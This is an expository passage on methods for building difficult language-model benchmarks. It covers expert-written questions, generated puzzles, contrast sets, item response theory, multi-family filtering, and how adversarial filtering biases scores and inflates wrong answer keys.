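GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, uses people to judge difficulty. Specialists write questions in their own field. Other specialists in that field then try to answer them, and so do skilled people from other fields, who can search the web. A question counts as hard if the specialists can answer it and the others can't. For GPQA Diamond, the strictest subset, both specialists who check a question must answer it correctly (Land and Bikel, 2026, *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*).

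This check lowers the share of questions with wrong keys, whereas an adversarial filter raises it, because a question stays only if other solvers agree with its key. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 draft questions have wrong keys, and that two checkers each answer 80% of the sound questions correctly and match a wrong key 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, both will agree with the key on an average of 608 sound questions and 0.5 questions with wrong keys. The share of wrong keys falls from 5% to about 0.1%. It would fall less if the writer and the checkers had learned the same mistakes.

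Expert authorship without such a check gives much less protection. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI reviewed FrontierMath, its collection of 350 difficult mathematics problems. The review began with an AI-assisted check and found errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI revised 135 of them and removed 12.

Questions that people find hard may not be hard for models, which is a weakness of using people to judge difficulty. *The Shared Word* (2026) compared people and models on Dutch word puzzles. Models generally did better on the puzzles that more people solved, but GPT-5.6 Sol still solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that all three human judgments had missed. A test like GPQA therefore isn't guaranteed to leave models room to improve, even when it is first released.

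Bowman and Dahl also worry that experts write about the problems that researchers already study, which gives a research community a lot of control over the benchmarks used to evaluate its work. Experts can be expensive too. According to systems-analysis.ru's *Humanity's Last Exam (benchmark)*, the prize fund for Humanity's Last Exam paid $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500.

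### Problems with a difficulty setting

A program can generate problems and compute their answers. It can make a multiplication test harder, for instance, by using longer numbers. The builder doesn't need to find a model that fails or wait for an expert who can solve the problems.

Hernández-Orallo's *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) extends this idea to puzzles that use ordinary knowledge. Each puzzle shows the start of a sequence and asks for the next five terms. One begins H, H, L, B, B, C, which are the first letters of the chemical symbols of the elements.

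1. One model writes a rule, and a verifier model runs the rule several times to check that it gives a consistent sequence.
2. The program shows more and more terms until no rival rule of similar complexity predicts a different continuation. The letters a, b, b, c, c are too few, because the next letter is c if the nth letter appears n times, and d if every letter after a appears twice.
3. The program looks for the cheapest hint that enables a small reference model to continue the sequence correctly. It keeps the puzzle only if it finds such a hint.

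The cost of that hint determines the difficulty of the puzzle, in bits:

Kt = the minimum over all working hints p of [c(p) + log₂ τ(p)]

Here c(p) is −log₂ of the probability that the small model gives the hint after seeing the sequence, so c(p) is higher for a less expected hint. τ(p) is the number of tokens (pieces of text) that the small model produces while working out the answer. For a hint with a probability of 1 in 2⁴⁰ that leads to 1,024 tokens of reasoning, the total is 40 + log₂ 1,024 = 50 bits.

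Of 151 puzzles, 107 gave consistent sequences, 71 of those passed the check for rival rules, and 51 had a hint that worked. The rank correlation between difficulty and success across 12 models was −0.79. Accuracy for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model, fell to one-third at about 190 bits, while the hardest puzzle was rated at 380 bits. The test therefore included puzzles too hard for the best model to solve reliably, with answers already known, which no adversarial filter can guarantee.

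This method still depends on the models used, though. Those figures come from Qwen3-14B as the small model. With Phi-4, only 38 puzzles had a working hint, and the hardest was rated at 187 bits. GPT-5.6 Sol's one-third point was 178, which left almost no room above it. Claude Fable 5.1 also moved from fifth to third place when the models are ordered by their one-third points. A puzzle enters this test because the small model succeeds with a hint, so there is no reason to expect the usual penalty from adversarial filtering. But Gemini 3.6 Flash wrote the rules, ran them and then took the test, and models often do well on tests they have written.

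Raising the difficulty setting can also change which ability the test measures. *Openhagen Worlds* (2026) generates experiments for AI agents to carry out at several levels. On one family of tasks, a model's success rate was 100% at the first level, 96% at the second and 6% at the third. The third level had more stages, though each was no harder than before, and the older records no longer fitted into the text the model could see. The drop was therefore largely a failure of memory. The tasks were sound, since a solver used to estimate the best achievable score still succeeded 92% of the time at that level. Someone who saw only the model's falling scores might have concluded that it was bad at designing experiments.

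### Small edits that change the answer

In a *contrast set*, a person makes a small edit to an existing question so that the right answer changes. For example, the invented review "The plot drags, but the last twenty minutes save it" is positive, but changing "save it" to "can't save it" makes it negative. TextFooler, the synonym-swapping program, instead made edits that were supposed to keep the right answer the same.

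The builder then counts a pair as correct only when a model gets both versions right. A model that ignores the edited words gives the same answer to both versions of a pair, so it gets only one right. Its ordinary accuracy is 50%, but its score on pairs is zero. (With two possible answers, random guessing gets 25% of pairs right.) The builder can therefore detect that a model is using the wrong part of the text without knowing which part, and without running any model during construction.

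Contrast sets can be about as natural as the test they start from, because a person writes the edits and most of the text stays the same. But they also inherit that test's gaps, and editors can test only the distinctions they think of, which is the limitation that automatic filters were meant to overcome. A small edit can leave readers unsure of the answer, so someone other than the editor should also answer each edited question. The pairs may also be easy for a strong model, and discarding the edits that a model handles correctly would be a return to adversarial filtering.

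### Questions that separate strong models from weak ones

Builders can also run many models on a pool and keep the questions that best separate strong models from weak ones. The usual tool is item response theory, the basis of AdvScore. It puts the chance P of a correct answer at σ(γ(β − θ)), where β is the model's skill, θ the question's difficulty and γ how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. A standard fitting procedure finds the values that make the observed table of right and wrong answers most probable. How much a question tells the builder about a given model, known as its Fisher information, is then

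I = γ² × P × (1 − P)

For a question with γ = 2 and a difficulty equal to the model's skill, P is 0.5 and I is 1. If the same question were two units easier, P would be 0.98 and I only 0.07, because the model would almost certainly get it right. If the question kept its original difficulty but had γ = 0.5, I would be 0.06, because luck would have more influence on the result.

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, fitted this model to the results of 102 language models on six benchmarks. Their program gives a new language model the most informative question, updates its estimate of that model's skill, and uses the estimate to choose the next question. They checked the estimates by using them to predict a model's rank on another test of the same ability. With ten questions, the predictions were off by 10.1 places on average, compared with 20.0 when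 they used accuracy on ten random questions. With 500 questions, the errors were 8.3 and 9.1 places.

The method also tends to avoid questions with wrong answer keys. A random sample of 100 MMLU questions contained 0.75 mislabeled ones on average, while the program's selections contained 0.01. Strong models' answers tend not to match a wrong key, so these models don't outscore weak ones on the question. Its γ is therefore low, and the program rarely picks it. A filter that keeps the questions a strong model fails would be especially likely to keep it.

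Land and Bikel used a four-parameter version of the formula to look for wrong keys directly:

P(correct) = c + (d − c) × σ(γ(β − θ))

The number c is the chance that a very weak model matches the key, and d is the chance that an extremely strong one does. For each question, they fitted one curve with d set to 1 and another with d set to 0. If the second fits better, models become less likely to match the key as they get stronger, which suggests the key may be wrong. They applied this to about 21,000 questions and 114 models. Excluding questions with no clear answer, 95% of the 200 most suspicious had wrong keys. GPT-5.4 judged whether the keys were wrong after comparing several strong models' assessments, so the check isn't fully independent of the disagreement the method detects.

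The same pattern can occur on a sound question. If weak models guess and strong ones all choose a plausible wrong option, the question looks mislabeled. A builder who deleted every suspicious question would lose some that expose weaknesses strong models share. Land and Bikel recommend treating the results as a list of questions to review.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a simpler rule for choosing training questions. The developers kept a question if a strong model's success rate was at least 12.5 percentage points above a weak model's, or if the weak model never succeeded. They note that when the weak model does better on a question, the official answer is often plausible but incorrect. The second condition admits questions that both models always fail, so it can't filter out those with incorrect official answers. The developers checked answers separately.

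### Item statistics depend on models too

A question's γ and θ describe how a particular group of models answered it. If most of the strong models in the group are from one family and share a misconception, a question about it will seem to get harder as skill increases. The program will avoid the question, and the family will score higher than it should. An adversarial filter has the opposite effect on the reference model's family. Land and Bikel left out models whose answers were too similar to another's, but they acknowledge that the remaining 114 are still equivalent to fewer than 114 independent models.

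The estimates can also be imprecise. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that only tens or hundreds of distinct models may be available, far fewer than the number of people who take a large exam. When Land and Bikel cut their group from 114 models to 7, the share of their 100 most suspicious questions that had wrong answer keys fell from 98% to 71%. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) found that an earlier method, which tried to estimate up to 15 separate abilities from 395 models, fit the data very poorly.

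Prompt wording and formatting also affect how difficult a question appears to be for a model. *Measured or Real?* (2026) ran 2,365 easy science questions under 32 combinations of prompt wording, option order and number of worked examples. The reliability of a question's difficulty for a given model was at most 0.65 (1 is perfect) under one combination. Averaging over all 32 raised it to at least 0.85, except for models that were only guessing. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues that values fitted to people need not apply to models, so borrowing the statistics from human exams might not help.

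Item statistics are also least useful for the hardest questions. Hofmann and colleagues explain that questions none of the fitted models solved all get the same maximum difficulty, so the program can't rank them until there are results from better models. *FrontierMat* (2026), a test of materials research, had 177 problems where scores varied among six models. On 73% of these, the models that did well on the rest of the test also tended to do better on the problem. But there were 129 problems that none of the five general-purpose models solved. These provide most of the test's headroom, and a table of failures isn't enough to tell whether they are hard or faulty.

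### How the methods compare

The ratings in this table are approximate, since a careful builder can improve on most of them.

| Method | Who or what sets difficulty | Dependence on a model family | Naturalness | Risk of wrong keys | Cost | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial filtering | The reference model's failures | High | Sentences unchanged, but an odd mix | High without strict checks | Low if a large pool exists | High at first |
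| Adversarial perturbation | A search for changes that cause failure | High for the model attacked, less clear for its family | Often poor | High | Low before human checks | High at first, but partly from broken items |
| Model-in-the-loop writing | People trying to fool a model | High | Good sentences, but an odd mix | Moderate with a second reader | Moderate | High at first |
| Sampling real use | The people who ask the questions | Low | High | Moderate, because some questions are ambiguous | High if only rare failures are of interest | Usually low |
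| Expert writing, as in GPQA | Skilled people outside the field | Low | Reads like an exam | Low if other experts must agree | High | Uncertain |
| Generated problems | A setting in a program | Low, or moderate if models write or rate them | Low | Low if the program computes the answer | Low after the initial work | Adjustable |
| Contrast sets | Human editors | Low | Close to the original test | Moderate without a second reader | Moderate | Uncertain |
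| Item statistics | The answers of many models | Moderate, and may favour common families | Depends on the pool | Lower than in the pool | Low if results already exist | No more than the pool has |

A builder can combine methods, for example by having independent experts check questions that a filter has selected. Adversarial selection is still useful because, apart from generated problems, none of the alternatives reliably produces a test that the best current models fail (last column).

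### Filtering with several model families

One way to reduce the bias is to filter against models from several families, so that the errors of a single family don't determine which questions are kept. Stump and colleagues did this for 100 research-level questions that 49 mathematicians compiled in spring 2026. Five models from different companies attempted each question, and the platform accepted it only if at most three of them answered correctly. The models' scores on the accepted questions were 44% for GPT-5.5, 15% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 13% for Claude Opus 4.7, 10% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 6% for Grok 4.3.

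This rule penalizes some models more than others. If questions had a strict order of difficulty, at most three models would answer a question correctly if and only if the fourth-best model got it wrong, so the rule would be equivalent to filtering on the fourth-best model. The top three would be penalized much less than the other two. Real questions don't have such an order, but GPT-5.5's large lead on this test may be partly due to the rule.

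Luck had some effect too. When GPT-5.5 attempted every question 20 more times, it was right in 52% of runs, up from 44%. Gemini rose from 15% to 20% and Claude from 13% to 15%. Selecting questions based on a single run should produce rises like these, but different settings in the later runs could also have contributed.

In September, Stump and colleagues ran newer models on all 100 questions and published, for each pair of models, the number of questions both solved. Readers can use those counts to work out what would have happened if a builder had kept only the questions that one of the new models failed.

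| Model | Solved, of all 100 | Solved, of the 25 that Claude Opus 5 failed | Solved, of the 9 that GPT-6 Astra failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 91 | 19 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 91 | 17 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90 | 18 | 4 |
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | 88 | 18 | 3 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 86 | 18 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 85 | 12 | 4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 79 | 9 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75 | 0 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 41 | 4 | 1 |

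On the full set, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were one question apart. On only the questions Claude Opus 5 failed, GPT-6 Sol would have scored 72% and Claude Opus 5.5 48%. With GPT-6 Astra as the reference model, Claude Fable 5.1 would have moved from seventh place to first, and GPT-6 Sol would have scored zero. These are single runs on very few questions, especially in the last column, but the scores shift in the direction we would expect from the error-overlap argument for models of the same family. The models are also much newer than those in Phang and colleagues' experiments.

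### The catch with requiring more failures

Keeping only the questions that several models get wrong raises the share with wrong answer keys. Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions have wrong keys, and each model correctly answers 90% of the other 950. Suppose also that the models' errors on those 950 are independent, and that no model ever gives the answer listed in a wrong key.

| Rule for keeping a question | Sound questions kept | Questions with wrong keys kept | Share with wrong keys |
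|---|---|---|---|
| One model fails | 95 | 50 | 34% |
| Two models both fail | 9.5 | 50 | 84% |
| At most three of five are right | 77 | 50 | 39% |
| All five fail | Almost none | 50 | Almost 100% |

If two models make errors independently, both fail only 1% of the 950 sound questions, or 9.5, while all 50 questions with wrong keys survive the filter. Wrong keys then make up 84% of the remaining questions (50 ÷ 59.5). Real models share errors, which lowers this share. With a correlation of 0.42, the figure found earlier for leading judges from different companies, both models would fail about 45 of the sound questions, and the share would be 52%. It would also be lower if models sometimes matched a wrong key. But filtering with two models still leaves a considerably larger share of wrong keys than filtering with one.

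A builder who uses such a rule needs a way to decide which keys to check first. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) counted how many of twelve models answered each of 3,076 medical questions correctly. Among the questions that all twelve missed, they flagged those on which at least eight models gave the same answer, then looked for recurring patterns in the flagged questions. A wrong key can produce such agreement, but so can a mistake that the models share.

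Allowing at most three of the five models to answer correctly is much safer than requiring every model to fail, and safer still if the questions start out hard. If each model were right on only 30% of the sound questions, four or more would be right on about 3% of them, so the filter would remove very few questions and the share of wrong keys would stay near 5%. However, many of the mathematicians went beyond the rule by revising questions after seeing the models' replies, even when the questions had already passed.

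Stump and colleagues also checked the questions after the models had attempted them. Contributors could see one another's questions and solutions, an AI-assisted review flagged 16 possible problems with the mathematics, and the authors re-examined the questions that remained unsolved. The review led to 12 mostly minor revisions and the removal of three questions. Authors later corrected four more answers, changing three of them to the answer GPT-5.5 Pro had given.

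By September, each of 99 of the 100 questions had at least one model whose answer matched the official one. Because the answers were meant to be impossible to guess, this is strong evidence that most of the official answers are now right. However, the best model had already reached 91%, which left little room to measure further improvement.

### Balancing one bias with another

Some builders use the same model family to write and filter the questions, hoping that its advantage as the writer will offset its penalty as the reference model. *AutoCodeBench* (2025), a programming test, used DeepSeek models to write and review the problems, then a small DeepSeek model to remove the easy ones. The filter lowered a Qwen model's score more than those of DeepSeek's larger models. The review by DeepSeek-R1 helped R1 itself, but it helped o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro more than it helped DeepSeek-V3. The two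 biases evidently didn't depend closely enough on which company made the model to cancel out.

Yoa and colleagues, whose procedure also combines writing and filtering, checked the net effect. For each of their four tests, they took the average score of models from the family that built the test and subtracted the average score of models from other families. The differences were close to zero. But a family whose models are ten points weaker than the rest should have a difference of −10 on a neutral test, so a difference of zero can hide a bias in its favour. Comparing each difference with the same family's difference on tests it didn't build would account for this.

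### Leaving reference models out of the ranking

A builder can leave the models used for filtering unranked, as Staab and colleagues did with their bias benchmark. This prevents the most unfair comparison, but it doesn't remove the bias against the reference model's relatives. If a benchmark filtered against Claude Opus 5 left that model off its leaderboard, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 would still have the lower scores shown above. Leaving out the whole family would be fairer, but readers usually want a leaderboard to include all the leading companies.

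An easier option is to use reference models that nobody needs to rank, such as old or small ones. They will filter out fewer easy questions, so the test will have less headroom, and models derived from them may still be on the leaderboard.

### Publishing scores on an unfiltered sample

A benchmark builder can set aside a random sample of the candidate pool before filtering, have people check it as carefully as the filtered questions, and report scores on both sets. If two models tie on the sample but are 30 points apart on the filtered test, the filter may be responsible for the gap.

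It is also enough to sample only the questions that the filter removed, because

pool score = (share kept × score on kept questions) + (share removed × score on removed questions)

In the earlier example, the filter kept 20% of the pool. Model B scored 60% on the kept questions and 85% on the rest, so its score on the full pool is 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 85 = 80%. Model A scored 0% on the kept questions and 100% on the rest, so its score is 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 100 = 80%. The models tie on the full pool, although B leads by 60 points on the kept questions.

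A sample of 200 questions would give a standard error of about 2.8 points for a model that scores 80%, and reducing it to one point would take 1,600 questions. The smaller sample can't rank leading models precisely, but it is enough to reveal a large distortion. When people test questions against the model as they write, the equivalent is to keep the drafts that the model answered correctly. This takes almost no extra effort, and SimpleQA could have used such drafts to measure how its filter affected OpenAI's lead over Anthropic. The drafts wouldn't show how watching the model had changed what people wrote, though.

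### Reporting accuracy by difficulty level

Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2023), in *Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty*, propose replacing the single score with a curve that shows a model's accuracy at each level of difficulty. Overall accuracy is a weighted average of the points on that curve:

accuracy = Σ p(h) × R(h)

where p(h) is the share of questions at difficulty level h, and R(h) is the model's accuracy at that level. Say that a model gets 95% of easy questions right, 80% of medium ones and 40% of hard ones. On a test with a 60/30/10 mix of the three levels it scores 85%, and on one with a 20/30/50 mix it scores 63%. The model is the same in both cases. Anyone who knows the curve and the original mix can calculate the 85% from results on the harder test.

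This works only if the questions at each difficulty level of the harder test are a fair sample of the questions at that level in the original. The builder can include more hard questions, but can't select questions on any basis other than difficulty.

The researchers tested the method on three sets of small images: handwritten digits, clothing, and objects such as animals and vehicles. They measured each image's difficulty as the average error of a collection of earlier models. To build a harder dataset, they combined a random sample with an equal number of the hardest remaining images. They then trained networks on the harder dataset, measured accuracy in five bands of difficulty, and used the resulting curve to estimate accuracy on the original mix. They compared these estimates with the actual accuracy, averaged over 20 repetitions.

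| Images and network | Score on the harder test | Estimated score on the original mix | Actual score on the original mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, convolutional network | 69.1% | 76.4% | 76.7% |
| Clothing, convolutional network | 80.2% | 90.1% | 90.7% |
| Clothing, simple network | 57.3% | 74.3% | 75.1% |
| Clothing, simple network, equal numbers of each garment among the hard images | 65.4% | 78.8% | 75.0% |

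The first three estimates are within a point of the true value. The last is almost four points too high, because balancing the garments changed which images were in each band. Some kinds of garment are harder to recognise than others, so the hard images in the balanced test were no longer typical of hard images in general.

Unlike an average, the curves also showed that some networks trained on the harder datasets improved on the hardest images but got worse on easy ones, particularly when the researchers had removed easy images from the training data.

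However, the method can't correct the scores on a test made of questions that one model got wrong. That model scores zero at every level of difficulty, so its reweighted score is still zero, not 80%. Other models in its family also score too low at every level, because the questions are ones that the family tends to miss. Mehrbakhsh and colleagues say that the original score can't be recovered if a builder has distorted the selection within levels in an unknown way.

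The method is more useful for designing the test. A builder could use many older models from different families to rate the difficulty of each question in the pool, then draw questions at random within each difficulty level, taking more from the hard ones. This would leave headroom without requiring any particular model to fail. Questions with wrong answer keys would still end up in the hardest level, since models of all kinds would miss them, but the builder would know which level needed the most checking.

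### Attacking every system equally

Bowman and Dahl think adversarial data could be useful in competitions. Organisers would measure how hard it is to find valid questions that each system fails, rather than test every system on questions that one model failed. A system would do well if people needed many attempts to find one it fails.

For example, writers could make 500 attempts to fool each of two systems, without knowing which system they faced. Neither system would be tested on questions chosen for the other's mistakes. If other people confirmed 75 failures for the first system and 50 for the second, the failure rates would be 15% and 10%. With a standard error of about 2.1 points, the 5-point difference would be fairly good evidence that the second system was harder to fool.

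Adversarial NLI produced figures of this kind as a by-product. Its writers fooled BERT more than twice as often as they fooled the RoBERTa models that replaced it. But the comparison wasn't fair, because the writers were allowed more tries in the second round and the rounds took place one after the other.

A real competition would need the same pool of writers, the same instructions and equal effort for every system. Even then, writers may know more tricks for a famous model, and may recognise it from its style. The result also measures how well a system performs against people trying to make it fail, which differs from how often it fails in ordinary use. Every new system would need its own attempts, made by writers who may have become more skilled since the last competition. Bowman and Dahl therefore suggest holding such competitions periodically and using a non-adversarial benchmark for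 frequent testing in between.
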